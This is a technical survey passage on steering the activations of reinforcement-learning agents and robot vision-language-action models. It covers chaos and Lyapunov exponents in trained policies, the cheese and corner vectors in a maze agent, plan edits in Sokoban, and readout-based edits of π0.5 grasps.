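*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) describes 1/λ, the *Lyapunov time*, as the point beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. Strictly, it is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so predictions stay useful for longer if the initial error is very small. An error of size d₀ reaches size D after ln(D/d₀)/λ steps. With λ = 0.16 per step, the Lyapunov time is about 6 steps, and an error of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 58. Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately adds only 14 steps.

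The same arithmetic applies to steering strength. If a robot's commands are real numbers, even a very weak edit changes the first command slightly. At this λ, making the edit ten times weaker delays the robot's switch to a different trajectory by about 14 steps. An agent with a few discrete moves may be less sensitive. If it always takes the most probable move and the edit never changes which move that is, its trajectory stays the same.

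In a chaotic setting, a different trajectory is no evidence that a steering vector worked as intended, because a random vector of the same length would also have changed it. A researcher has to compare the two vectors over many rollouts and check whether only the steering vector shifts the results in the intended direction.

### Lyapunov exponents of trained policies

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured these exponents in seven simulated control tasks. They trained policies with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (TD3) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on futures that model predicts. In the Pointmass task, the agent moves a point to a target. In the two Cartpole tasks, a cart balances a pole, and in one of them it has to swing the pole up first. In the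 other four tasks, a two-legged Walker has to stand, walk or run, and a Cheetah has to run.

For each algorithm and task, they trained three policies from different random seeds and tested each from 20 start states. They shifted each coordinate of the state in turn by 0.0001 and tracked the differences between the shifted and original trajectories for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps, they recorded how much the differences had grown, then shrank them back to a small size. Without this rescaling, two trajectories soon get as far apart as the system allows, and the measured growth stops. They also kept the differences at right angles to each other to prevent them from all turning towards the direction of fastest growth.

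| Task | SAC and TD3 | Exponent with Dreamer V3 | Exponent with Dreamer V3 and the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | stable | 0.0326 | −0.0275 |
| Cartpole Balance | stable | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Cartpole Swingup | stable | 0.0149 | 0.0235 |
| Walker Stand | chaotic | 0.1688 | 0.0654 |
| Walker Walk | chaotic | 0.1614 | 0.1405 |
| Walker Run | chaotic | 0.1345 | 0.1106 |
| Cheetah Run | chaotic | 0.0337 | 0.0283 |

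All three algorithms earned high rewards, so chaos wasn't a sign of failed training. Young and Pugeault attribute the stable cases to the reward, which in the simple tasks is high when the system stays in one place. In one Walker run with SAC, changing the torso's initial angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different motion after about 50 steps.

Their remedy changes the training of Dreamer V3. The learned model predicts three plausible futures from the same state, and the training penalises the policy if these futures differ a lot. The exponent fell in six tasks and rose in Cartpole Swingup, but only Pointmass became stable. Rewards stayed similar in most tasks. When six of the tasks were tested with random noise in the observations, the new policies did better than ordinary Dreamer V3 in four and about equally well in two.

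A walking robot's maximal exponent in this test is at least zero, however good its policy is, because the state includes the robot's horizontal position. On flat ground, a robot that starts a centimetre further forward stays a centimetre ahead, and a constant difference has an exponent of zero. An exponent of 0.16 is still clear evidence of growth, but a value very close to zero may come from harmless shifts like this one.

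The exponent is also an average over a whole run, and the growth may be concentrated in a few steps. *UF-RNN* (2025) gives a hint of this in a robot that opens doors. Its network predicts how its own internal state will develop. The exponent of these predictions, rather than of the robot's actual motion, peaked at branch points such as grasping the doorknob.

Nasir and Zenati compute a separate exponent for each start state over a limited number of steps. They use the largest exponent in a region to set an upper limit on how far apart two runs can end. For a policy that balances a pendulum upright, this limit guarantees a distance below 0.05 after 20 steps only if the two starts are within 0.00000003 of each other. Yet the simulated runs all converged to the upright position. A limit based on the worst start state can therefore be far too high for the others.

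### Different states, same result

Two rollouts can have very different states but the same results. Steady walking is a *limit cycle*, a repeating motion that nearby motions approach. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics (2018)* reports a learned policy that makes the two-legged robot RABBIT's walking settle into such a cycle.

*Shape versus timing* (Wang, Gill and colleagues, 2019) compares how brief and lasting changes affect a cycle. After a small, brief push, the motion returns to the same cycle but runs slightly ahead of or behind its old timing. A small lasting change produces a new cycle with a different shape and period. A steering vector applied at every step is a lasting change.

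Suppose a robot's stride takes 50 simulation steps, and an edit makes it take 51 and cover 2% more ground, so the robot's speed stays the same. After 1,275 steps, the edited robot is half a stride behind, so it has its left foot forward when the unedited one has its right foot forward. After 2,550 steps, their strides line up again. The difference in joint angles repeatedly becomes large and then disappears, even though a reward for walking speed would not change. This difference doesn't grow exponentially, so it isn't a sign of chaos.

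Young and Pugeault found the same split between states and rewards in some of their tasks. They treated the sequence of rewards as its own trajectory and measured its exponent. With Dreamer V3, the states in Pointmass and both Cartpole tasks diverged, but the rewards converged. The system kept moving within a region where all states earned high rewards. In the Walker and Cheetah tasks, the rewards diverged as well.

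Converging rewards show only that the remaining differences don't affect the task's reward. The cart's exact position can still matter, for example if a person is standing next to it. The results can also differ after the states have converged. A car that runs a red light because of an edit may be back in its lane at normal speed a minute later, but the penalty remains in its return.

The statistics of trajectories may be stable even when individual trajectories are unpredictable. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic map, xₜ₊₁ = m·xₜ(1 − xₜ), which is chaotic for some values of m. Two nearly equal starting values soon lead to unrelated sequences, but over a long time both sequences spend the same share of steps in each part of the range. An edit could therefore change every trajectory in such a system and leave the average result almost the same.

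They also compare two mathematical bounds. The first concerns the return of a single trajectory. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, and assume that the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. If two trajectories start a distance d apart, their returns differ by at most d(1 + γK + (γK)² + …), with one term per step. With K = 1.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the sum in brackets never exceeds 100. With γ = 0.99, it reaches about 57,000 after 100 steps. This is only an upper limit, so real differences may be much smaller.

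The second bound applies to the whole probability distribution of returns and uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If one step stretches this distance by at most a factor K′, and γK′ is below 1, the distributions of returns from two nearby starts differ by at most d/(1 − γK′). Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that noise in real tasks often makes K′ much smaller than K, but they acknowledge that the two are equal if the environment is deterministic and fully observed.

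The argument about noise is weak when the noise is simply added to the next state, because K′ is then as large as K. Two nearby states lead to two copies of the same distribution, shifted by the distance between the noiseless next states, and the Wasserstein distance between the copies is exactly that shift. Noise can still even out the statistics over many steps, but this theorem requires a small stretching factor at every step. For an edited agent, it is safer to run many rollouts and compare the distributions directly.

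### The same environment with another policy

Each of these kinds of dynamics depends on the policy as well as the environment. Young and Pugeault also tested a controller that never acts, and the exponent was zero in all seven control tasks. Trained policies made some of the same environments stable and others chaotic.

Young and Pugeault (2026) provide more direct evidence in *GIFT*, where they change trained policies but not the environments. They attribute much of the chaos to parts of the state that the reward ignores. For example, the reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so the policy isn't rewarded for correcting small differences elsewhere. To encourage these corrections, they run the trained policy from 128 start states and keep the run with the highest reward. They then train the policy further, with a new reward for staying close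 to that run and moving along it.

Across the six Walker and Humanoid tasks tested, the exponents of SAC policies decreased by factors of about 8 to 56. On the humanoid's walking task, the exponent decreased from 0.192 to 0.003, while the average total reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940. Part of that gain came from fewer falls, so growing deviations in this task had led to falls, which are absorbing events.

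The method did much less for policies trained with another algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). Young and Pugeault's table shows reductions of about threefold at most with PPO, and a slight increase in one task, although their text reports a roughly tenfold reduction for both algorithms. The PPO humanoids already had low exponents of about 0.01 before the extra training, but they earned fewer than 100 of 1,000 possible points, and a robot that hardly does anything can be very stable. These exponents aren't directly comparable with the ones from 2024 because the two papers calculate them differently.

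If further training can make a chaotic agent stable, an activation edit could make a stable agent chaotic. A small change may be enough, as the logistic map shows. Rudd-Jones and colleagues train agents to hold x at 0.737, the resting point of the map with m = 3.8, by raising or lowering m by at most 0.1 at each step. The trained agents gradually suppress the chaos. Without control, each step multiplies a small deviation from the resting point by −1.8, so x jumps from one side of it to the other by growing amounts.

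We can work out a simple controller for this task by hand. Raising m by 9.3 times the current deviation cancels almost all of it in one step, as long as the deviation is below about 0.011. We can then compare two edits to this controller:

- An edit that adds 0.02 to every command moves the resting place by only about 0.004. The system stays stable.
- An edit that weakens the controller's reaction leaves part of the deviation in place. At half strength, each step multiplies the deviation by −0.9, and it still fades. At 40% strength, the factor is −1.08, so the deviation grows until the controller can no longer hold the system near its resting point.

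In the scalar model, the added 0.02 changes b and the weaker reaction changes a. A steering vector could weaken the reaction by shifting the later layers' inputs to values where those layers respond less to the agent's situation.

Similar changes occur in robots. In *Advanced turning maneuver of a multi-legged robot using pitchfork bifurcation (2021)*, a many-legged robot can no longer keep walking straight once the stiffness of one of its joints passes a critical value. The researchers changed the robot's body rather than its policy, but a policy also determines how strongly a robot resists sideways deviations, so an edit might have the same effect.

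To test whether an edit has changed the dynamics, a researcher can start two *edited* rollouts very close together, measure how fast they separate, and compare the exponent with that of two unedited rollouts started the same way. Comparing one edited rollout with one unedited rollout can't replace this test, because the distance between them also includes the constant push b.

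## What happened when maze and puzzle agents were steered?

An edited agent in a maze can recover from a wrong turn by walking back, and only reaching the goal is final. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, a single push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have edited agents in both settings, but most of their measurements cover single decisions rather than whole rollouts.

### A maze agent with more than one goal

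Mini and colleagues examined a maze agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Its network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory of earlier steps. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and the episode ends with a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. In later tests the cheese could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes to the top-right corner and occasionally to neither.

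The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and then separate. Mini and colleagues call this branch point the *decision square*.

In about 5,200 mazes with a decision square, the unedited agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more even when the walk was equally long, which is odd because the agent has to walk around the walls. An edit to this policy therefore acts on a different balance between cheese and corner in every maze.

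### Which activations carry the position of the cheese?

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels whose positive values moved when the cheese moved.

These channels were tested by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other location.

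In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, but also some other information. The agent didn't always go to the cheese position from the other maze. When the new activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

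The effect is much smaller when averaged over all free squares. In 30 mazes, replacing the channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average when the cheese position was random, and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels, chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. At most squares, the cheese's position probably makes little difference to the next move, so the average is small even though the effect is large at the square that matters most, as in the corridor example.

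### Moving the target with one activation

In channel 55, the activation at the cheese's position is normally about 0.6. Setting one activation elsewhere in the channel to +5.5 often makes the agent walk towards the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trial and error on a single maze.

The edit works best for targets near the path from the start to the top-right corner, and it can't send the agent everywhere. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels works slightly better. Putting real cheese at the target works better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

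To compare the edits, they calculated a *normalised path probability* for each target. If the shortest path to it has n steps, this is

(π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁))^(1/n),

the geometric mean of the probabilities of taking each correct step. They removed the cheese and averaged the result over all target squares. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all 11 channels.

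The two numbers are averages per step, so the 7% difference between them compounds over a path. If the agent has the same probability of taking the correct step everywhere on a 20-step path, its chance of completing the path without a mistake is 0.647²⁰, or about 0.00017, with the first edit. With the second, it is 0.695²⁰, or about 0.0007, which is four times as high.

An agent can step back and try again, so these chances are not the share of rollouts that reach the target. Suppose it walks along a straight corridor whose end is 20 squares away. It moves forward with probability 0.647 and back otherwise, and stays in place if it bumps into the wall behind the start. It reaches the end after about 64 steps on average. If the probability of moving forward is 0.695, it needs about 49 steps, so the fourfold difference in the chances becomes a 23% difference in travel time.

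Averaging over targets can also hide large differences between them. If the score were 0.95 for half the targets and 0.344 for the other half, the average would still be 0.647, but the agent would take the direct path to targets 20 steps away in 18% of rollouts instead of 0.017%.

A geometric mean can also conceal a bad junction, as this comparison of 20-step paths shows:

| Probability of the correct step | Normalised path probability | Chance of walking the path without a mistake |
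|---|---|---|
| 0.647 everywhere | 0.647 | 0.017% |
| 0.695 everywhere | 0.695 | 0.069% |
| 0.95 everywhere | 0.95 | 36% |
| 1 everywhere except 0.01 at one junction | 0.794 | 1% |

The path in the last row has a higher score than either edit's average, but the agent takes the wrong turn 99% of the time. If the agent can never get back from the wrong branch, it has only a 1% chance of reaching its destination. On the path with 0.95 at every step, a mistake may add only a step or two.

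For this maze agent, a researcher can calculate the exact chance of reaching any target within any number of steps, without running a rollout. The network has no memory, so its action probabilities at each square stay the same throughout a rollout, as long as the edit and the maze don't change. Running the edited network once for every free square gives all the probabilities needed for the calculation.

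### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

Mini and colleagues computed the cheese vector with the agent on the start square, then applied it throughout the maze. On the start square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations for the same maze without cheese. On other squares the result may not match, because the agent's position has changed the activations.

Subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding it had practically no effect.

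If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more. Mini and colleagues suggest that subtracting it hides the cheese at one location, so adding it would only repeat a signal the network already has.

Tests in other mazes support this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze also works in another with different walls, but only when the cheese lies within about two tiles of its original position. In several mazes, subtracting the vector gave the same behaviour as removing the cheese, but in one of the mazes shown the behaviour differed, so the explanation is incomplete. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent, which suggests that the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

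A second vector attracts the agent to the top-right corner. To compute it, the researchers opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. The cheese vector showed the opposite pattern, working when subtracted but not when added. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, the agent showed both effects.

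The asymmetry between adding and subtracting the cheese vector doesn't hold for every network. In a 2023 post, Turner, who supervised the maze study, describes tests on other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in larger or smaller regions. Subtracting the vector worked in nearly all the networks that ever went out of their way for cheese. In the network trained with a 6 by 6 region, adding the vector also increased cheese-seeking in the maze tested.

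Adjusting the steering strength made no noticeable difference in the main experiments, so Mini and colleagues added or subtracted each vector once. Turner tried a wider range of strengths for the corner vector in one maze. A strength of 0.5 had a small effect, and 1 attracted the agent strongly to the corner. At 5 and 10, the agent still behaved roughly sensibly. At 20, it became much more likely on every square to move down or left, away from the corner.

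### Where the steered agent ended up

The drop from 0.81 to 0.03 is a single-step effect at one square. Its effect on the rollout depends on how often an agent that goes the other way comes back to choose again. Suppose the branch towards the cheese always leads to it. Let p be the probability of choosing that branch, and r the probability that an agent which doesn't choose it later returns to the decision square. Without a time limit, the chance of ever reaching the cheese is

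p / (1 − (1 − p)r).

If the agent never returns to the junction, subtracting the vector lowers its chance of reaching the cheese from 81% to 3%. If it returns 90% of the time, the chance falls from 98% to 24%. With a return rate of 99%, the edited agent still reaches the cheese in 76% of rollouts. The edit may also change the return rate, because it acts on the squares beyond the junction too.

In the maze Turner uses as his main example, the unedited agent settles in a dead end below the top-right corner. Adding the corner vector reverses the preferred direction in the rightmost column, and the agent goes up to the corner instead.

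A moderate change in probabilities can shift where an agent ends up like this. Suppose an agent in a closed column of ten squares moves down with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4, and stays in place when it hits an end. In the long run, it spends about 38 times as much time on the bottom square as on the top one. Swapping the two probabilities changes each by only 0.2, but it reverses this ratio.

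Vectors from other mazes sometimes led the agent to an unintended place. A corner vector from a small maze sent the agent to the centre of a larger one, and it had no apparent trouble getting there. In another maze, a transferred vector sent the agent up and then right, but not quite to the corner. Turner read these results from maps that mark the edited policy's preferred direction on each square with an arrow. The maps show where the policy tends to lead, but they don't give a success rate.

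A member of the team estimated off the cuff that, in the largest mazes, edits to the cheese-tracking channels succeeded about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and about 14% of the time for targets in the bottom right. Nobody had counted rollouts, so these numbers are weak evidence for anything beyond top-left targets being easier than bottom-right ones.

### An agent with several things to collect

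One experiment counted where the agent actually went in Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. In a full game, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. The experiment used a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one of the four objects in each arm. The unedited agent still collected the blue key in 93% of trials, although it could have gone straight to the gem.

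The researchers then added the same number to every activation in a layer. In a late layer, adding 4.8 made the agent collect the green key in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it collect the red key in 52%. In an earlier layer, adding 0.3 made it collect the red key in 75%. Steering the agent to the red key therefore required a negative number in the late layer but a positive one in the earlier layer, and it was hard to predict which number would lead to which object. With the largest positive and negative numbers, the agent more often collected nothing.

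In normal play, strongly negative activations mark the areas that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects objects. Adding a positive number to the activations may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. It's less clear why subtracting leads the agent to the red key.

In a full game, a constant edit would stay active after the agent picked up its first key. The network's activations would rise as usual, but the edit would be added on top, so it could also distort the next choice. A test that covers only the first object can't measure this.

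### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent must push every box onto a target. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent's network carries activations from one move to the next and runs through its three layers three times before each move.

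Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that extract a particular piece of information from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions formed paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The researchers interpret these paths as the agent's plan. The network extended the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when a route turned out to be blocked. Editing the activations that represent the plan could make the agent adopt and carry out a different one.

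Those edits were tested on 200 simple handcrafted levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on difficult levels from a standard collection. Instead of always adding the same vector, they calculated the smallest change that would give the probe the desired answer:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p).

Here p is the probe's list of weights, ‖p‖ is its length, and h·p is the probe's score for a direction such as "up". If the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises the score to exactly 30. If the score is already 35, the edit adds nothing. The edit also sets the scores for the other directions to zero. This is a simple form of feedback-controlled steering, although it responds only to the represented plan, not to where the boxes actually go.

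They then counted how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The *average* figure covers 24,000 tests. For the *best-case* figure, they tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The last column below shows how often at least one of three independent attempts would succeed, given the average rate.

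| What the probe predicts | Average success | Best-case success | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box to push | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target to fill | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The probe for the agent's own direction was quite accurate, but editing activations along it rarely changed what the agent did. Being able to read information from activations doesn't mean that editing it will steer the agent.

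Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case figure because the edits seemed to move boxes only when this didn't cause an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent avoided pushing a box against a wall if it would later need to move the box away again. The rise from 49.3% to 82.5% is weak evidence for this explanation, since three attempts would produce a similar rise anyway.

If the explanation is right, however, the edit would fail most often at the moves that do permanent damage. Its effect on whole trajectories would then be milder than its average success rate suggests, whereas an edit that acts mainly at a dangerous branch point would have a larger effect than its average suggests.

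### What happens when the edit stops?

Taufeeque and colleagues could keep the agent on one of two equally good plans by holding an edit in place. When they forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. They suggest this may happen because they edited only the activations for the current square of the box, agent or target, which left parts of a conflicting plan in the activations for other squares.

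*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a mechanism in a Sokoban network that fits this suggestion. The network has channels that each represent one direction of movement. High activation at a square means the agent will push a box in that direction if the box is there. The network's connections extend these plans from square to square, starting from both the boxes and the targets. The unedited squares around an edited one could therefore help rebuild the old route.

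Replanning can't undo a push the agent has already made, though. In the 2024 experiments, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, earned 1 point for placing a box on a target and earned 10 for finishing the level. Levels ended after 120 steps. If an edit makes the agent take one step aside and one step back, it loses 0.2 points. If the edit instead traps the last box in a level the agent would have finished at step 40, the agent loses 11 points for the box and the level, plus 8 points for the 80 extra steps, a total of 19. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that once a level has become unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out.

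Another of their experiments changed the agent's actions directly. Before its first push, the agent often walks in a small circle, which gives the network more time to improve its plan. Whenever it was about to circle, the researchers made it wait for the same number of steps instead, which left the board in the same state. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves it would have made after circling for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the training levels.

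In the remaining levels, the two runs diverged sooner, even though they had continued from the same board. This is probably because the network had received different observations while walking and waiting, so its memory held different activations. An activation edit could leave a similar difference in memory after it stops.

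## What happens when a robot's vision-language-action model is steered?

When a robot arm grasps an object, it can change the scene as well as its own position, so its actions can be harder to undo than those of a maze agent, which can usually walk back. Researchers have edited activations in the vision-language-action (VLA) models that control such arms, and most of their tests measure outcomes over whole rollouts.

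### From a camera image to a motor command

A VLA model first converts patches of the camera image and pieces of the written instruction into *tokens*, lists of numbers that a transformer network processes together. Each layer of the network then updates the tokens using information from other tokens. Buurmeijer and colleagues distinguish two common designs, which produce commands in different ways.

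OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, generates each command token by token, as a language model writes a sentence. The command consists of seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides each number's range into 256 bins and picks the highest-scoring bin for each number in turn, using its earlier picks as input. An edit changes the bins' scores, but the command changes only if a different bin scores highest for at least one number. That number then jumps to the new bin's value, and the ones after it may change too.

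The second design uses *flow matching*. One example is π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, which Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe in detail. A vision-language model with three billion parameters processes the images and the instruction. A smaller transformer with 18 layers, the *action expert*, then produces 50 commands at once. It starts from 50 commands of pure random noise, A₀, and improves them in ten steps:

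Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + (1/10) × v(Aₖ, images, instruction).

In training, the expert learned directions v that lead from noise to the movements in human demonstrations. The starting noise differs each time, so the same edit in the same state can produce different movements.

An edit to π0.5 can be made in either the vision-language part or the expert. The vision-language part runs once per new image, and each of its layers stores values that the expert reads. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that editing the output of the last vision-language layer does nothing, because the model discards that output. Edits in earlier layers reach more of the expert. When they removed 16 random features at once from the first layer, success on one group of ten simulated tasks fell from 98% to 8%, but the same test near the last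 layer left it at 96%. An edit inside the expert acts directly on the activations that become the movement, at each of the ten refinement steps.

### Neurons chosen by the words they resemble

Häon, Stocking, Chuang and Tomlin introduced steering of VLA models in 2025, in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*. They edit the feed-forward parts of the transformer, whose output is a weighted sum

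a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, its *value vector*. To select the neurons that they hold at a constant, they compare the value vectors with the vectors that represent words in the model's vocabulary, and group those that resemble words such as "up". Grant and colleagues report that these edits changed the speed and lift height of OpenVLA and of π0-FAST, a token-by-token relative of π0.5. The physical tests used a UR5 robot arm.

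The method needs no labelled examples, but the chosen neurons contribute the same amount whether the hand is far below its target height or already above it.

Jin and colleagues tried the method on a real robot arm that had learned to approach red or yellow chips. They gave it the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" and steered with value vectors that resembled words for one of the two colours. In ten rollouts per condition, the arm didn't consistently prefer the intended colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Ten rollouts could easily miss a small effect, but they would have revealed a reliable switch between colours.

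### The smallest edit that moves a readout into range

Buurmeijer and colleagues begin with something they want to control, such as the vertical part of a command or the choice between two grasps. They run the model on recorded inputs, average one layer's activations over all tokens to get a list x, and fit a linear *readout*

y = w·x + b

that predicts this quantity. It is a probe, like those in the Sokoban studies. Across four models, readouts of the hand's position explained 81% to 100% of the variation in held-out recordings. Readouts of the commands were less accurate, and their accuracy was about a third lower on real robot data than in simulation.

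The researchers then choose a target range for y. If y is above the upper end, they add

u = (y_max − y) × w / ‖w‖²

to every token, which moves the readout exactly to y_max. Any part of u at right angles to w would make the edit larger without moving the readout, so no smaller edit would do. If y is too low, they use y_min instead, and if it is already in range, they add nothing. Like the similar edit in Sokoban, this is feedback-controlled steering that responds only to the model's activations.

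Suppose the readouts in three situations are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the target range is 0.7 to 0.9. A fixed vector that adds 0.5 gives 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, so only the middle one is in range. The computed edit adds 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which brings all three to 0.7. The formula guarantees only the readout, so the command may change by more or less than the readout does, and the result of the rollout may not change at all.

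Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the effect on single commands by adding αw at one layer and varying α. They compared π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with π0-FAST. In both models, larger values of α generally produced larger average changes in all six movement commands. The gripper command, which is either open or closed, followed α less regularly. Edits in later layers had less effect, possibly because the activations there are larger, so adding the same vector changes them proportionally less.

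The same researchers then ran π0.5 with the edits switched on. The table gives the share of rollouts with the preferred result. Each method had 100 rollouts for the simulated bottle, and each task on a real arm had 50.

| Preferred result | Unedited | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Readout edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base, not its top (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
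| Grasp a mug of coffee by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

In the bottle task, the fixed value vectors moved the result in the wrong direction. When the arm had to respect a height limit while carrying an object, they kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of rollouts but never produced a lift of at least 20 cm. The readout edit greatly improved compliance with both limits, and the arm still completed most of its tasks.

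For the height limits, the researchers also sampled up to 100 movements at a time from the unedited model and carried out one that met the limit, or the closest if none did. Fewer than 10% of rollouts complied, so the unedited model rarely produced such movements by chance, and the readout edit did more than select among its usual ones. Clipping the commands also worked well. For the lower limit, the correction had to begin with a margin of 4 cm, because the hand can rise only a little in each step. Clipping is an obvious choice for a height limit, but not for a goal such as "take the handle", because no single command corresponds to it.

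Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the readouts to 50 rollouts of the unedited policy, so the results don't show how well a readout transfers to a new task. They didn't compare the readout edit with a random edit of the same size in these rollouts. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. In the blender and oven tasks, success meant picking up the right object, and they didn't test whether the robot could finish the task.

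### How long can an edit still change a grasp?

The effect of steering a robot's hand downward depends on whether it has already grasped the object. While the hand is approaching a wine bottle, the steering moves it closer to the bottle's base. After the fingers have closed around the top, the same steering moves the hand and bottle down together, and the hand still grips the bottle in the same place.

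Suppose an edit lowers a robot's hand by 2 mm per step as it reaches for a bottle. The effect on the grasp depends on when the edit starts. If it starts 40 steps before contact, the fingers close 8 cm lower. If it starts ten steps before contact, they close 2 cm lower, which may still be near the top of the bottle. If it starts after contact, the fingers stay at the same place on the bottle.

Buurmeijer and colleagues also note a limit early in a rollout, when the activations may not yet show which grasp the robot will choose. An edit based on a readout therefore has to act after the choice becomes readable and before the fingers close. In the 27% of bottle rollouts that still ended with the wrong grasp, the readout may have been wrong, or it may have become correct too late.

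A robot that has learned to let go and try again can correct a bad grasp of a bottle. But if it grasps a mug of coffee by the rim, it puts a finger in the coffee, and a second attempt can't undo that.

### Replaying one task's activations in another

Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded π0.5's activations while it successfully performed one simulated task. Then they gave it a second task, with its own scene and instruction, and at every step replaced the activations of the 50 action tokens in the expert's last two layers with the recorded ones.

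The arm completed the second task in only 2.6% of 1,968 rollouts. To see what it did instead, the researchers compared the direction of its commands with those in normal rollouts of both tasks. By this measure, it followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time. They also compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 rollouts, allowing for differences in speed, and 87% were closer to the recorded task.

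The two measures disagreed most on long tasks, where the commands favoured the recorded task in 95.8% of rollouts but the paths did so in only 45.8%. Grant and colleagues attribute this gap to rollouts that ended early, which made the path comparison misleading. With only 24 long rollouts, the path figure is also uncertain. The choice of measure mattered even more in other models. For GR00T N1.5, a model developed for humanoid robots, the share of rollouts favouring the recorded task fell from 57.0% to 6.7% when the researchers compared the hand's velocity instead of the commands and also counted near-ties.

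A control with random vectors of the same length helps to separate steering from damage. In 200 rollouts, the random vectors cut success from 95% to 30% on one group of tasks and from 92% to zero on another, but they didn't steer the arm towards the recorded task. Almost any large change can make a task fail, but sending the arm towards another task required the right activations.

The researchers repeated the test on a real UR10e arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. When they injected activations recorded during block stacking, the arm followed the block-stacking task in 26 of 26 rollouts, although the instruction was about the toy. When they swapped the tasks, the arm followed the injected toy task in 18 of 26 rollouts. It never switched tasks without injected activations, and it switched once in 48 rollouts with random vectors. The researchers then moved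 the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, sometimes on a different block and sometimes on nothing.

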